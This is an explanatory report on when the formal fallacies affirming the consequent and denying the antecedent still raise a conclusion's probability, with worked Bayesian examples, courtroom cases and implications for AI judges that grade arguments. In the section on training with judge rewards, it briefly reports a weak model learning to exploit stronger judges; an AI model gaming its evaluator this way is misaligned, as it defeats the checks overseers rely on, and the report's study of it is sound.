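# When formal fallacies are sound probabilistic inferences, and how AI judges should rule

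## What a formal fallacy is, and which AI systems rule on arguments

A formal fallacy is an argument whose logical form is invalid, whatever its subject. Two of the best known start from a conditional, "if p then q", where p is the antecedent and q the consequent. Affirming the consequent (AC) means inferring p from the conditional and q. Denying the antecedent (DA) means inferring not-q from the conditional and not-p. Logic textbooks teach students to reject both, but people reason in these ways every day, and the evidence they cite often does make their conclusion more likely. Language models now grade answers, look for fallacies and choose between competing arguments, so the people who build these systems have to decide when the models should reject such an inference.

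### Four inferences from one conditional

The standard example comes from Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations*. Aristotle observed that because the ground is wet after rain, people who see wet ground suppose it has been raining, "whereas that does not necessarily follow". A second premise can affirm or deny either half of the conditional "if it has rained, the ground is wet", which gives four inferences.

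| Inference | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens (MP) | It has rained (p) | The ground is wet (q) | Yes |
| Modus tollens (MT) | The ground is not wet (not-q) | It has not rained (not-p) | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent (AC) | The ground is wet (q) | It has rained (p) | No |
| Denying the antecedent (DA) | It has not rained (not-p) | The ground is not wet (not-q) | No |

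The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The conditional "if it has rained, the ground is wet" rules out only rain with dry ground. If we add the premise that it has rained, it follows that the ground is wet. If we instead add that the ground is dry, it follows that it has not rained. But if we add that the ground is wet, it doesn't follow that it has rained, because a sprinkler could have wet the ground. Denying the antecedent (DA) is invalid for the same reason, since the ground can be wet even when it has not rained.

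A formal fallacy is invalid because of its form, whatever its subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes formal fallacies as arguments that readers can easily recognize as instances of an invalid form. It contrasts them with informal fallacies, such as a bad appeal to authority, whose weakness is easier to see without formal notation. Thompson Rivers University's *Formal fallacies*, a logic textbook page, illustrates denying the antecedent with an argument about Kant and deontology, and points out that a reader who knows neither word can still tell that the argument is invalid.

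An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples closely related to affirming the consequent (AC). The first argues that all basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. The second argues that all popes reside at the Vatican and John Paul II resides at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. Both have the same invalid form, but the second had true premises and a true conclusion when John Paul II was alive.

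Aristotle thought people make this mistake because they treat consequence as convertible, as if "if p then q" implied "if q then p". In his examples, people infer rain from wet ground, they take bile for honey because both are yellow, and orators argue that a man is an adulterer because he dresses smartly or wanders about at night. None of these conclusions follows necessarily. Still, wet ground is surely better evidence of rain than smart clothes are of adultery, and the concept of validity does not capture that difference.

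### Support, probability and Bayes' theorem

An argument is either valid or not, but premises can support a conclusion to different degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), the premises of a valid argument provide total support for the conclusion, while those of a good inductive argument provide some degree of support, perhaps measurable on a numerical scale. That scale measures how close the premises come to guaranteeing the conclusion, so a valid argument scores highest even if its conclusion was nearly certain beforehand. From here on, "support" instead means how much the premises raise the probability of the conclusion. Strong support in this sense may still leave a conclusion improbable if its probability was very low to begin with.

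In *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, Godden and Zenker (2015) call an argument probative if its premises give the conclusion some support, and cogent if it meets whatever standard of reason-giving suits the situation. A wet pavement may be a probative reason to believe it has rained, but not a cogent one if a court case depends on it. Logicians reserve the word "sound" for valid arguments with true premises, but applied to inductive reasoning it means, more loosely, that the premises support the conclusion as strongly as the arguer claims.

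On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A conditional probability is a degree of belief in one thing supposing another is true. P(wet | rain), read "the probability of wet ground given rain", is the share of the rainy possibilities in which the ground is wet. P(rain | wet) is the share of the wet-ground possibilities in which it has rained. The two can differ greatly. On a street where sprinklers run every morning, P(wet | rain) may be 1 while P(rain | wet) is close to 0, because the sprinklers also wet the ground on days without rain.

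A person's degree of belief before a piece of evidence arrives is the prior, and the revised degree of belief afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 0.2 amounts to odds of 1 to 4. On learning q:

posterior odds of p = likelihood ratio × prior odds of p

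likelihood ratio = P(q | p) / P(q | not-p)

The denominator of that fraction is the background rate, or how often q occurs when p is false. In Aristotle's example, it is how often the ground is wet on days without rain. A likelihood ratio above 1 means q supports p, a ratio below 1 means q counts against p, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes, give an example of evidence that strongly supports a conclusion that is still improbable. Marfan syndrome is a genetic disease of connective tissue. In their illustrative figures, 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of several eye problems, compared with 7% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 10. But only 1 person in 15,000 has the syndrome. Finding one of the eye problems makes the syndrome about ten times as likely, but its probability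 is still below 0.07%.

Another of their examples shows the effect of the background rate. Two people have left blood at a crime scene, one of type O, which 60% of the local population have, and one of type AB, which 1% have. The likelihood ratio for presence at the scene is 50 for a suspect with type AB blood and about 0.83 for a suspect with type O, so the type O match is weak evidence against presence. The same conditional holds for either suspect: if this person was there, blood of this person's type would be there. The ratios differ because type O blood would quite likely have turned up anyway, and if the type O suspect was one of the two, only one other person could have left the rare type AB blood.

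### What "if" commits a speaker to

Textbooks read "if p then q" as the material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false. The main rival reading goes back to a 1929 remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He suggested that when two people argue over whether q will happen if p does, they add p hypothetically to what they know and then work out how strongly to believe q. On this reading, the credibility of the conditional is the conditional probability P(q | p).

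The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a case that shows how far the readings can diverge. Someone is 90% certain that Sue will get no job offer, and thinks there is a 1% chance that she will get an offer and decline it and a 9% chance that she will get one and accept it. Supposing that Sue gets the offer, the probability that she declines it is 10%, so that is how credible "if Sue gets the offer, she will decline it" is on this reading. The material conditional is true if Sue gets no offer or she declines one, so its probability is 91%. Few people with those beliefs would be 91% confident in the sentence.

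Experiments also support the conditional-probability reading. Oaksford and Chater (2020), in *New Paradigms in the Psychology of Reasoning*, report that several studies have found people judging conditionals by P(q | p), and that no experiment has produced the values that the material reading predicts. They are leading advocates of the probabilistic approach, and philosophers have not settled the matter. Paul Grice defended the material conditional by arguing that the odd cases are true but misleading to say. David Lewis proved in 1976 that no proposition has a probability equal to P(q | p) under every assignment of probabilities, which makes it hard to combine the conditional-probability reading with treating conditionals as ordinary statements that are true or false. Both readings make MP and MT valid and AC and DA invalid, so the dispute has limited bearing on how to rule on the four inferences.

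On the conditional-probability reading, someone who says "if it has rained, the ground is wet" asserts only that P(wet | rain), the numerator of the likelihood ratio, is close to 1. The speaker leaves the background rate open, which affects even MP when the premises are uncertain. If P(q | p) is 0.9 and P(p) is 0.5, then by Oaksford and Chater's formula the probability of q can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, depending on the background rate.

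But a valid form guarantees its conclusion a minimum probability, given the probabilities of its premises. The logician Ernest Adams showed that the conclusion's improbability (one minus its probability) can never exceed the sum of the premises' improbabilities, so two premises that are each 99% certain guarantee a conclusion at least 98% certain. DA guarantees no minimum, because even when both premises are certain, its conclusion can have any probability from 0 to 1. The same is true of AC if the conclusion's prior probability is also unspecified.

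### AI systems that rule on arguments

In this report, an AI judge is a language model or classifier that rules on an argument. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *LAMUS* (2026), which presents a collection of legal arguments from US case law, lists education, benchmarking AI systems, legal reasoning and content moderation among the practice's uses.

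Some AI judges grade other models' answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the prompt for one of them, Arena-Hard-Auto. The judge must first write its own answer, then compare two assistants' answers with it and "identify and correct any mistakes or inaccurate information". This instruction is so broad that the model has to decide whether an invalid but well-supported inference counts as a mistake.

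Fallacy detectors have the narrower task of assigning a passage to one of several fallacy types or to a class labelled "valid" or "none". *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) distinguishes detection, deciding whether an argument is fallacious at all, from classification, naming the fallacy. In these benchmarks "valid" means only that the argument is not fallacious, so a good inductive argument belongs in that class even though it is not deductively valid.

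Debate judges read competing arguments and pick the better one. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, do a simple version of this task by choosing between arguments about a ban on single-use plastics. The model's choices aligned well with human judgment on that topic when checked against 288 people, who each compared ten pairs. The check measured preference, though, and people may prefer an argument that gives its conclusion little support.

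Some assistants also check a user's own text. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes a similar use, in which language models tutor lay people about fallacies through Socratic questioning. Another model, QwQ-32B, then judged whether the tutors had avoided a list of known faults.

A ruling can also be used to train a model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for questions that have no single checkable answer. The judge marks each criterion in a weighted rubric True or False, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria marked True divided by the total of the positive weights. The model writes several answers to the same question (eight in these experiments), and the training algorithm reinforces those that scored higher than the others. Suppose the rubric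 includes "the reasoning contains no fallacy", and the judge marks this criterion False for every instance of AC. Answers that reason well from evidence to its likely cause then lose reward, and the model learns to avoid writing them.

It is hard to tell from a judge's accuracy how large that effect would be. On medical and scientific questions, Zhang and colleagues found that one judge model agreed with the reference labels less often when it scored answers from 0 to 10 than when it labelled them True or False. Training on the scores still produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the scores distinguished between answers that had received the same True or False label. Training can also teach a model to exploit its judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a relatively weak model, Llama-3.1-8B,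 learned with enough training to produce patterns that exploited much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

### False alarms and misses

A judge's false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable arguments that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of bad arguments that it passes. Neither rate means much without the other, since a judge that passes every argument has no false alarms but misses every bad argument. If a detector flags a bad appeal to authority but names the wrong fallacy, that is a classification error and counts as neither a false alarm nor a miss.

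"False positive" means different things in different papers. In fallacy detection, a "positive" is a flagged argument, so the false-positive rate that Singh and colleagues discuss is the false-alarm rate. In the rubrics of Zhang and colleagues, a "positive" is a criterion that the answer satisfies, so if the criterion is that the answer contains no fallacy, a false positive is a missed fallacy.

A judge that ruled on form alone could catch every instance of affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent without any information about rain or sprinklers. It would also flag a gardener who infers rain from a wet lawn when nobody has watered it that week. Whether that flag is a false alarm depends on the background rate and on whether the gardener called rain certain or only likely.

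## How much support the two forms give their conclusions

Whether a wet lawn is good evidence of rain depends largely on how often the lawn is wet after a dry night. To calculate the probability that it rained, a judge also needs to estimate how probable rain was beforehand and how reliably rain wets the lawn. These three estimates determine the probability of the conclusion for all four inferences, both valid and invalid.

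### Four probabilities from one table

Oaksford, Chater and Larkin (2000), in *Probabilities and Polarity Biases in Conditional Inference*, built a model to predict how readily people endorse each inference. They assumed that people endorse an inference in proportion to the probability of its conclusion given its second premise. The same formulas also give the probability that a careful reasoner should assign to the conclusion. They use three parameters:

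- a = P(p), the prior probability of the antecedent
- b = P(q), the prior probability of the consequent
- e = P(not-q | p), the rate of exceptions to the conditional

For instance, a white raven would be an exception to "if a bird is a raven, then it is black". The three parameters determine the probability of each of the four combinations of p and q.

| | q | not-q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a(1 − e) | ae | a |
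| not-p | b − a(1 − e) | 1 − b − ae | 1 − a |
| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

The antecedent has probability a, and q accompanies it in a share 1 − e of cases, which gives the top left cell. The column for q must add up to b, so the cell below holds whatever remains. The other two cells follow in the same way. The second premise of an inference restricts attention to one row or column, and the probability of the conclusion is the relevant cell divided by the total of that row or column:

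MP: P(q | p) = 1 − e

AC: P(p | q) = a(1 − e) / b

DA: P(not-q | not-p) = (1 − b − ae) / (1 − a)

MT: P(not-p | not-q) = (1 − b − ae) / (1 − b)

If the conditional has no exceptions, e is 0 and both MP and MT equal 1, as they should for valid arguments whose premises are certain. AC equals a/b and DA equals (1 − b)/(1 − a), and either can be very high or very low.

Some combinations of estimates are impossible. In an example from Oaksford and colleagues, p has a probability of 0.9, q has a probability of 0.5, and q is false in a quarter of the cases where p is true. p and q together would then have a probability of 0.675, which is more than the 0.5 given to q. The DA formula returns a "probability" of 2.75. Anyone who collects the three estimates separately should check for this kind of conflict.

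It is often easier to estimate the background rate than P(q) itself, and one gives the other:

P(q) = P(p) × P(q | p) + P(not-p) × P(q | not-p)

The DA formula is also very simple in these terms, since P(not-q | not-p) is 1 minus the background rate. But the conditional and the second premise do not supply that rate. *Denying The Antecedent Probabilized* (2014) notes that a probabilistic MP depends on one value, which the conditional supplies, while a probabilistic DA depends on three. Godden and Zenker object on these grounds that any support for an AC or DA conclusion comes from facts not stated in the argument.

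### The condition for positive support

The equation for P(q) is a weighted average of P(q | p) and the background rate, so P(q) lies between the two as long as p is neither certain nor impossible. This is enough to determine when the invalid forms support their conclusions.

The AC formula is the prior P(p) multiplied by P(q | p)/P(q). The result is higher than the prior exactly when P(q | p) is higher than P(q), which happens exactly when P(q | p) is higher than the background rate. For DA, the conclusion ends up with probability 1 minus the background rate, compared with a prior of 1 − P(q). That is an increase exactly when the background rate is lower than P(q), which again happens exactly when it is lower than P(q | p). So AC and DA have the same condition for positive support:

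P(q | p) > P(q | not-p)

The size of the increase also depends on the gap between these two probabilities. If d is P(q | p) minus the background rate, the algebra gives the following.

| Inference | Increase in the conclusion's probability |
|---|---|
| MP | (1 − a)d |
| MT | a(1 − a)d / (1 − b) |
| AC | a(1 − a)d / b |
| DA | ad |

All four changes in probability have the same sign as d. When a conditional has exceptions, MP and MT therefore raise the probability of their conclusions only if d is positive, and the same is true of AC and DA. If q is less common when p is true than when p is false, learning p makes q less likely, even though the argument from p to q is MP.

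A conditional without exceptions almost always meets the condition, because P(q | p) is 1 and the background rate cannot be higher. In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya treated this case as a law of plausible reasoning: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. Brasoveanu's course slides, *Basic Probability Theory (II)* (2012), give short proofs that AC and DA can never lower the probability of their conclusions in this case, though they can leave it unchanged. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau give an example in *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. On Mondays, trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes, and today they are running every 15 minutes. If they do so every day of the week, today's schedule is no evidence that today is Monday.

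The conditional can also have many exceptions. Brasoveanu considers the claim that a man who has recently escaped from prison will plausibly be wearing handcuffs and an orange jumpsuit. Most escapees may well have changed their clothes, but if escape makes the outfit more likely, the outfit also makes escape more likely, because positive support is always mutual. Brasoveanu also suggests that AC and DA improve when "probably" is added to the conclusion. The proofs, however, show only that the conclusion becomes more probable, and it may still be improbable.

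### One conditional, two background rates

In two hypothetical towns, it rains on 5% of nights, and the ground is still wet in the morning after 90% of rainy nights. In the first town, hardly anyone waters a lawn, and the ground is wet after 2% of dry nights. In the second, many people have sprinklers on timers, and the ground is wet after 30% of dry nights.

Out of 1,000 nights in either town, 50 are rainy, and 45 of those leave the ground wet. In the first town, 19 of the 950 dry nights also leave the ground wet, which makes 64 wet mornings in total. The probability of rain given wet ground is therefore 45/64, or 0.70. In the town with sprinklers, 285 of the dry nights leave the ground wet, which makes 330 wet mornings and lowers the probability to 45/330, or 0.14.

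| Inference and conclusion | Few sprinklers: before → after | Many sprinklers: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MP: the ground is wet | 0.064 → 0.90 | 0.33 → 0.90 |
| MT: it has not rained | 0.95 → 0.995 | 0.95 → 0.993 |
| AC: it has rained | 0.05 → 0.70 | 0.05 → 0.14 |
| DA: the ground is not wet | 0.936 → 0.98 | 0.67 → 0.70 |

A resident of either town could say "if it has rained, the ground is wet" with the same confidence. A judge who looked only at the form and the conditional would have to rule the same way on both AC arguments, although wet ground makes rain more likely than not in one town and leaves it improbable in the other. Both arguments do support their conclusion, since wet ground multiplies the odds of rain by 45 in the first town and by 3 in the second.

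The DA results show why the final probability can mislead. Learning that it has not rained raises the probability of dry ground from 0.936 to 0.98 in the first town, and from 0.67 to 0.70 in the second. A person who heard the argument and then found the ground dry might credit the argument, even though the conclusion was already probable and the argument made it only slightly more so. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, likewise measure the strength of an argument by how much it raises the probability of its conclusion.

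There are other ways to measure the change, and Eva and Hartmann leave it to experiments to determine which best matches people's judgments. The choice makes some difference in the first town, where DA adds only 0.044 to the probability of dry ground but cuts the probability of wet ground from 6.4% to 2%. Someone who must avoid wet ground might reasonably care about that reduction. In the second town, DA changes little on either measure.

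The formula for DA, ad, shows why the increases are so small. Rain was already improbable, so learning that it hasn't rained changes little. DA becomes much stronger when p was fairly probable beforehand. In an example of Brasoveanu's, Ryan gives the dog Digby a treat if Digby rolls over on command. Suppose Digby rolls over half the time, and gets a treat on 90% of those occasions but on only 2% of the others. Before we know what Digby did, the probability of no treat is 0.54. If we learn that Digby did not roll over, it rises to 0.98.

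A good AC can also be stronger than an MP. Suppose that trains on some line run late on 60% of rainy days and 50% of dry days, and that one day in five is rainy. A passenger argues that if it rains the train will be late, that it is raining, and that the train will therefore be late. This argument is an MP, but rain raises the probability of a late train only from 0.52 to 0.60. If the passenger is only 70% sure that it is raining, the probability is 0.57. In the town with few sprinklers, the AC argument raises the probability of rain from 0.05 to 0.70, which is both a larger increase and a higher final probability than this MP gives.

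### Reading the conditional backwards

A person who rejects every AC ignores real evidence. The opposite error is to treat P(q | p) as if it were P(p | q). In both towns, rain wets the ground 90% of the time, so a person making this error would conclude from wet ground that rain is 90% probable. The correct probabilities are 70% in one town and 14% in the other. The error ignores both the background rate and the prior. When it involves evidence of guilt, statisticians call it the prosecutor's fallacy. Korb suggests that it may arise because people read conditional probabilities as "if-then" statements, which are easy to mistake for their reversals.

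DNA evidence shows how large the error can be. Suppose a DNA profile from a crime scene occurs in 1 person in 100,000, and any of a million people could have left it. The person who left it will match, and about 10 others will match by chance. If there is no other evidence, a suspect who matches has a probability of about 1/11, or 0.09, of being the source. A prosecutor who says there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the suspect is innocent has confused the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match.

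The match is still extremely strong evidence, since it raises the probability from one in a million to one in eleven. If other evidence had already brought the probability to 1%, the match would raise it to about 99.9%. Dismissing the inference as affirming the consequent would therefore be as wrong as accepting the prosecutor's figure. UnHerd (2024) describes a man whose conviction was overturned after a statistician explained the difference between the two probabilities, and who was convicted again at a retrial.

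The best-known British example concerned Sally Clark, whom a jury convicted of murdering her two infants. The expert witness Roy Meadow had put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. As the Open University explains, he multiplied this figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. The multiplication is correct only if the deaths are independent, and a shared genetic or environmental cause would make a second death more likely after a first. Korb mentions a study in which the risk of recurrence was five times the background rate. Applying that to Meadow's starting figure gives a chance of about 1 in 15 million for two deaths.

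Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) pointed out that some press reports had interpreted the figure that way. The jury had to weigh two explanations, and although two natural deaths in one family are very rare, two murders may be rarer still. If two natural deaths occurred in 1 family in 15 million and two murders by a parent in 1 in 100 million (the second figure is invented for illustration), natural deaths would be about seven times as likely as murder, given two dead infants and no other evidence. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's conviction in 2003.

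People make the same mistake outside court. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine discusses the writer Leonard Mlodinow, who tested positive for an infection. The odds were still 10 to 1 against his being infected, because he belonged to a low-risk group. The odds would be about that if, say, 1 person in 10,000 in the group is infected and the test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 1,000. The Centre also describes someone who waits too long for a reply to a message and concludes that the other person no longer loves them. A late reply would be likely if love had faded, but late replies have many causes that are more common, so this is AC with a high background rate and probably a low prior as well.

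### Abduction and successful predictions

Much reasoning from evidence to causes has the form of AC. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called it abduction and gave it a schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reprints. The schema's premises are that someone has observed a surprising fact and that the fact would be entirely expected if some hypothesis, A, were true. The conclusion is that there is some reason to suspect A.

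Except for the word "surprising", this is AC with a modest conclusion. The word matters because a surprising fact has a low P(q), which is the denominator in the formula a(1 − e)/b. If A would make the fact a matter of course, then 1 − e is close to 1, so the fact multiplies the probability of A by a large factor. An unsurprising fact multiplies it by little more than 1, as with the trains from Hilversum. Peirce concluded only that there is reason to suspect A, which is all that a large factor can justify when the prior is unknown.

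Harry Frankfurt raised two difficulties for Peirce's schema in 1958. Peirce had described abduction as the operation that introduces new ideas into science, but the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so somebody must have thought of it beforehand. Frankfurt also doubted that the schema selects the hypotheses worth testing, because infinitely many hypotheses can account for a given fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even if infinitely many hypotheses account for a fact in the sense of entailing it, perhaps only a few explain it satisfactorily.

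Bayes' theorem makes Frankfurt's second difficulty more precise. If two rival hypotheses both entail q, then learning q multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, 1/P(q), so their ratio doesn't change. Assuming that rain and hosing always leave the ground wet, wet ground is equally good evidence that it rained and that a fire engine hosed down the street. We prefer rain because it was more probable beforehand. To tell the two apart, we would need an observation that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, such as wet roofs.

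Most philosophers today use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, although Peirce never mentioned a best explanation. In *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, Dellsén (2024) describes this inference as scientists evaluating theories by how well they would explain the available evidence. Philosophers disagree about what makes one explanation better than another and whether being the best is a good enough reason to believe it. In *Affirming the explanandum*, Trpin (2024) connects the modern version directly with AC. He argues that inferring a hypothesis from the explanandum, the fact that needs explaining, is rational when learning that fact raises the hypothesis's probability sufficiently. The inference is most likely to meet this condition when the fact is certain or nearly so and the hypothesis explains it strongly.

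Scientific predictions work the same way. *Evaluating Inductive Logic*, a textbook chapter from University of Minnesota Libraries, teaches students to write an explanatory argument as "if P then Q; Q; therefore P", where P is the explanation and Q is an observable outcome, and acknowledges that this is also the form of affirming the consequent. Its example is Halley's comet. If Newton's mechanics is correct and applies to comets, a comet on a particular orbit should return around the end of 1758. A comet did appear that December.

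How strongly the comet's return supported Newton depends on how likely such a comet was if Newton was wrong. Comets bright enough to notice were not very rare, but one on the right orbit at about the right time would have been a remarkable coincidence. If we put the probability of that coincidence at 1 in 100, the comet's return multiplied the odds in Newton's favour by nearly 100. A prediction that some comet would appear within a few decades would have given Newton almost no support, even though it would also have come true. Newton's mechanics later turned out to be only approximately right, and Einstein's general relativity replaced it, so this AC gave strong support to a conclusion that was, strictly speaking, false.

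Several successful predictions can raise a hypothesis's probability a lot, even if each one is weak evidence. In the town with sprinklers, wet ground multiplies the odds of rain by 3. If a hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.05 and makes three successful predictions, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, its odds grow by a factor of 27 and its probability reaches about 0.59. This assumes that the predictions are independent, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. If one other cause would produce all three outcomes, the later successes add much less than the first. Treating them as independent would repeat the error behind the figure of 1 in 73 million, though the error is easier to miss here.

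### What validity still adds

If an invalid argument can be stronger than a valid one, we need a reason to prefer valid forms. Pruss (2012) points out that the usual reason is incomplete. MP never leads from true beliefs to a false one, and AC sometimes does, but this comparison covers only people whose beliefs are all true to start with. It therefore doesn't show that MP is the more effective way of getting to the truth.

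Part of the answer is that a valid argument needs less information. If we are certain that rain always wets the ground and that it has rained, we can conclude that the ground is wet in both towns without counting sprinklers. For AC and DA, even if the premises are certain, we can't tell how probable the conclusion is without estimating the background rate (and, for AC, the prior). This makes valid arguments especially useful between people who disagree about background facts, since they can agree on the conclusion if they agree on the premises.

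The advantage remains when the premises are somewhat uncertain. In *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic*, Pfeifer and Kleiter (2006) worked out the range of probabilities that the premises allow for each conclusion when nothing else is known. If the conditional's probability, P(q | p), is 0.99 and the second premise's probability is 0.9, their method gives these ranges.

| Inference | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion | Highest possible |
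|---|---|---|
| MP | 0.891 | 0.991 |
| MT | 0.899 | 1 |
| AC | 0 | 0.909 |
| DA | 0.001 | 0.901 |

The premises of modus ponens and modus tollens set a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. With affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, that lower bound is at or near zero, so the premises effectively set only an upper bound. Pfeifer and Kleiter trace the problem with affirming the consequent to P(q | not-p), which the premises allow to be anything from 0 to 1.

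The minimum probability that a valid argument guarantees its conclusion falls as the number of premises grows. Under Adams's rule, the conclusion's improbability is at most the sum of the premises' improbabilities, so twenty premises that are each 99% certain guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 80% certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) adds that this worst case can occur if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. A premise that the argument doesn't need has no effect on the guarantee, however doubtful it is. So it is worth checking whether the conclusion follows without a very doubtful premise before objecting to the argument because of it.

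These results describe beliefs at one moment. Eva and Hartmann ask what happens when a person learns the premises of an argument and revises earlier beliefs. One difficulty is how to represent learning a conditional. In their example, gold is in exactly one of a country's four quarters, each equally likely. Given that the gold is in the west, the chance that it is in the south-west is one half. Someone then says that "if the gold is in the west, it is in the south-west" has a probability of one half, which should change nothing. But the material conditional, which is false only if the gold is in the north-west, has a probability of three quarters. Reading the statement as a material conditional would mean lowering that probability to one half, which would needlessly double the probability of the north-west.

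Eva and Hartmann avoid this by treating a conditional as a constraint on P(q | p). The learner adopts the probabilities that satisfy the constraint and differ least from the old ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then suppose that the learner becomes certain of the conditional and somewhat more confident of the second premise. The conclusion of MP or MT becomes more probable whatever the learner believed before, but the conclusion of AC or DA may become less probable.

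The first town shows how DA can fail in this way. Initially, 936 mornings in 1,000 are dry, including 5 that follow rain. Suppose a resident becomes convinced that rain always leaves the ground wet, and also lowers the probability of rain slightly, from 0.05 to 0.048. Both changes make the premises of DA more probable. But the first change turns the 5 dry mornings after rain into wet ones, while the second adds only about 2 dry mornings. The probability of dry ground falls from 0.936 to 0.933, so evidence for the premises has made the conclusion less probable. The same can happen with AC if the increase in the probability of q is too small to offset the loss of the cases of p without q, which the conditional has ruled out. With MP, becoming surer of rain and becoming surer that rain wets the ground both make wet ground more likely.

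Eva and Hartmann therefore distinguish the reliability of a scheme from the strength of a particular argument. MP and MT are reliable because, under these conditions, evidence for their premises always supports their conclusions. A particular MT may still be weak, such as the one that raises the probability of no rain from 0.95 to 0.993, and a particular AC may be strong.

They also found that MP can lower the probability of its conclusion when the conditional becomes more credible without becoming certain. Suppose a doctor believes that patients who take a herbal remedy have only a 20% chance of recovering within a week, because mostly very ill people take it, while other patients have a 70% chance. One patient in ten takes the remedy, so a patient the doctor knows nothing about has a 65% chance. New evidence persuades the doctor to raise the 20% to 40%, and then the doctor learns that this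 patient has taken the remedy. The doctor is now more confident both that the patient will recover if they take the remedy and that they have taken it, but the probability of recovery has fallen from 65% to 40%. A judge who sees a valid form with an uncertain conditional therefore still has to ask about the background rate.

Some invalid arguments are as reliable as valid ones. Eva and Hartmann show this for arguments whose conclusion entails all of their premises, when the premises are ordinary statements and not conditionals. If a theory logically entails an observation, any evidence that the observation is real either supports the theory or leaves its probability unchanged. AC has no such guarantee in general, because its conditional is usually a further claim about the world that someone has to learn. When logic or mathematics alone establishes the conditional, there are no cases of p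 without q to rule out, so AC can't make p less probable.

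## What the argument claims and what it leaves unsaid

The claim that wet ground proves it has rained is wrong in both of the towns described above, while the claim that it has probably rained is right only in the town with few sprinklers. A judge therefore needs to know which claim the arguer meant before using the probabilities, and the arguer's wording often fits either one.

Burke (1994), in *Denying the Antecedent*, discusses an arguer who says that capital punishment would be justified if it deterred murder, but it doesn't, so it isn't justified. On its face, this argument is a case of denying the antecedent (DA). We can read the argument in at least four ways, which differ in what would refute the arguer. In the last column of the table, we assume that capital punishment does not deter murder.

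| Reading | What the arguer claims | What would still refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The two stated premises guarantee that it is not justified | The invalid form is enough |
| Likelihood | Without deterrence, it is probably not justified | A good chance that something else justifies it |
| Unstated premise | Only deterrence could justify it | Any other justification |
| Reply to an opponent | Deterrence is no reason to think it justified | Nothing |

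Sometimes a speaker is explaining a fact rather than arguing for it. In a Paul Erdman book that Burke quotes, a character tells J. J. that he would have been invited if the matter had been any of his business, but it wasn't, so he got no invitation. J. J. already knows he wasn't invited. The speaker is telling him why, and an explanation of an agreed fact doesn't have to prove it.

### Hearing "if" as "only if"

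Burke prefers the third reading of the capital punishment passage. He takes the stated conditional as a preface telling the audience that the arguer has no objection in principle and would change sides if the evidence on deterrence changed. The argument itself is then a modus ponens (MP) with the unstated premise that if capital punishment doesn't deter murder, it isn't justified. Burke defends this reading with what he calls a principle of fairness, which says that we should not choose the reading that contains a fallacy unless the text or its context favours it.

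Of the 81 books on Burke's shelves, nearly all of them logic textbooks, 17 described DA as common, tempting or easy to confuse with a valid form. Yet in those books and numerous articles he found only nine real passages that anyone had accused of it, and none whose wording clearly made the conditional a premise. In "if A then B, and not A, so not B", the "and" suggests that both statements it joins are premises. Nearly all the real passages had "but" or a full stop there, which leaves open whether the conditional is a premise. One translation of a verse in the Gospel of John came closest, but that reading depended on the word "therefore", which Burke could not find in four other translations. The sample is small and was picked by textbook authors, but it suggests that writers rarely commit themselves to DA in print as plainly as in the textbook form.

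Critics have pointed out that the arguers stated their conditionals, while the only evidence for the unstated premise is the reader's wish to be charitable. Jonathan Adler added in 1994 that people tend to think of these innocent readings only after someone has alleged a fallacy. He also gave a case where the innocent reading and the charge of fallacy are both correct. A child says that Dad won't allow basketball unless the homework is done, and that the homework will get done, so Dad must allow it. The child may mean "if and only if", but perhaps only because the child has wrongly assumed that the conditional works in both directions.

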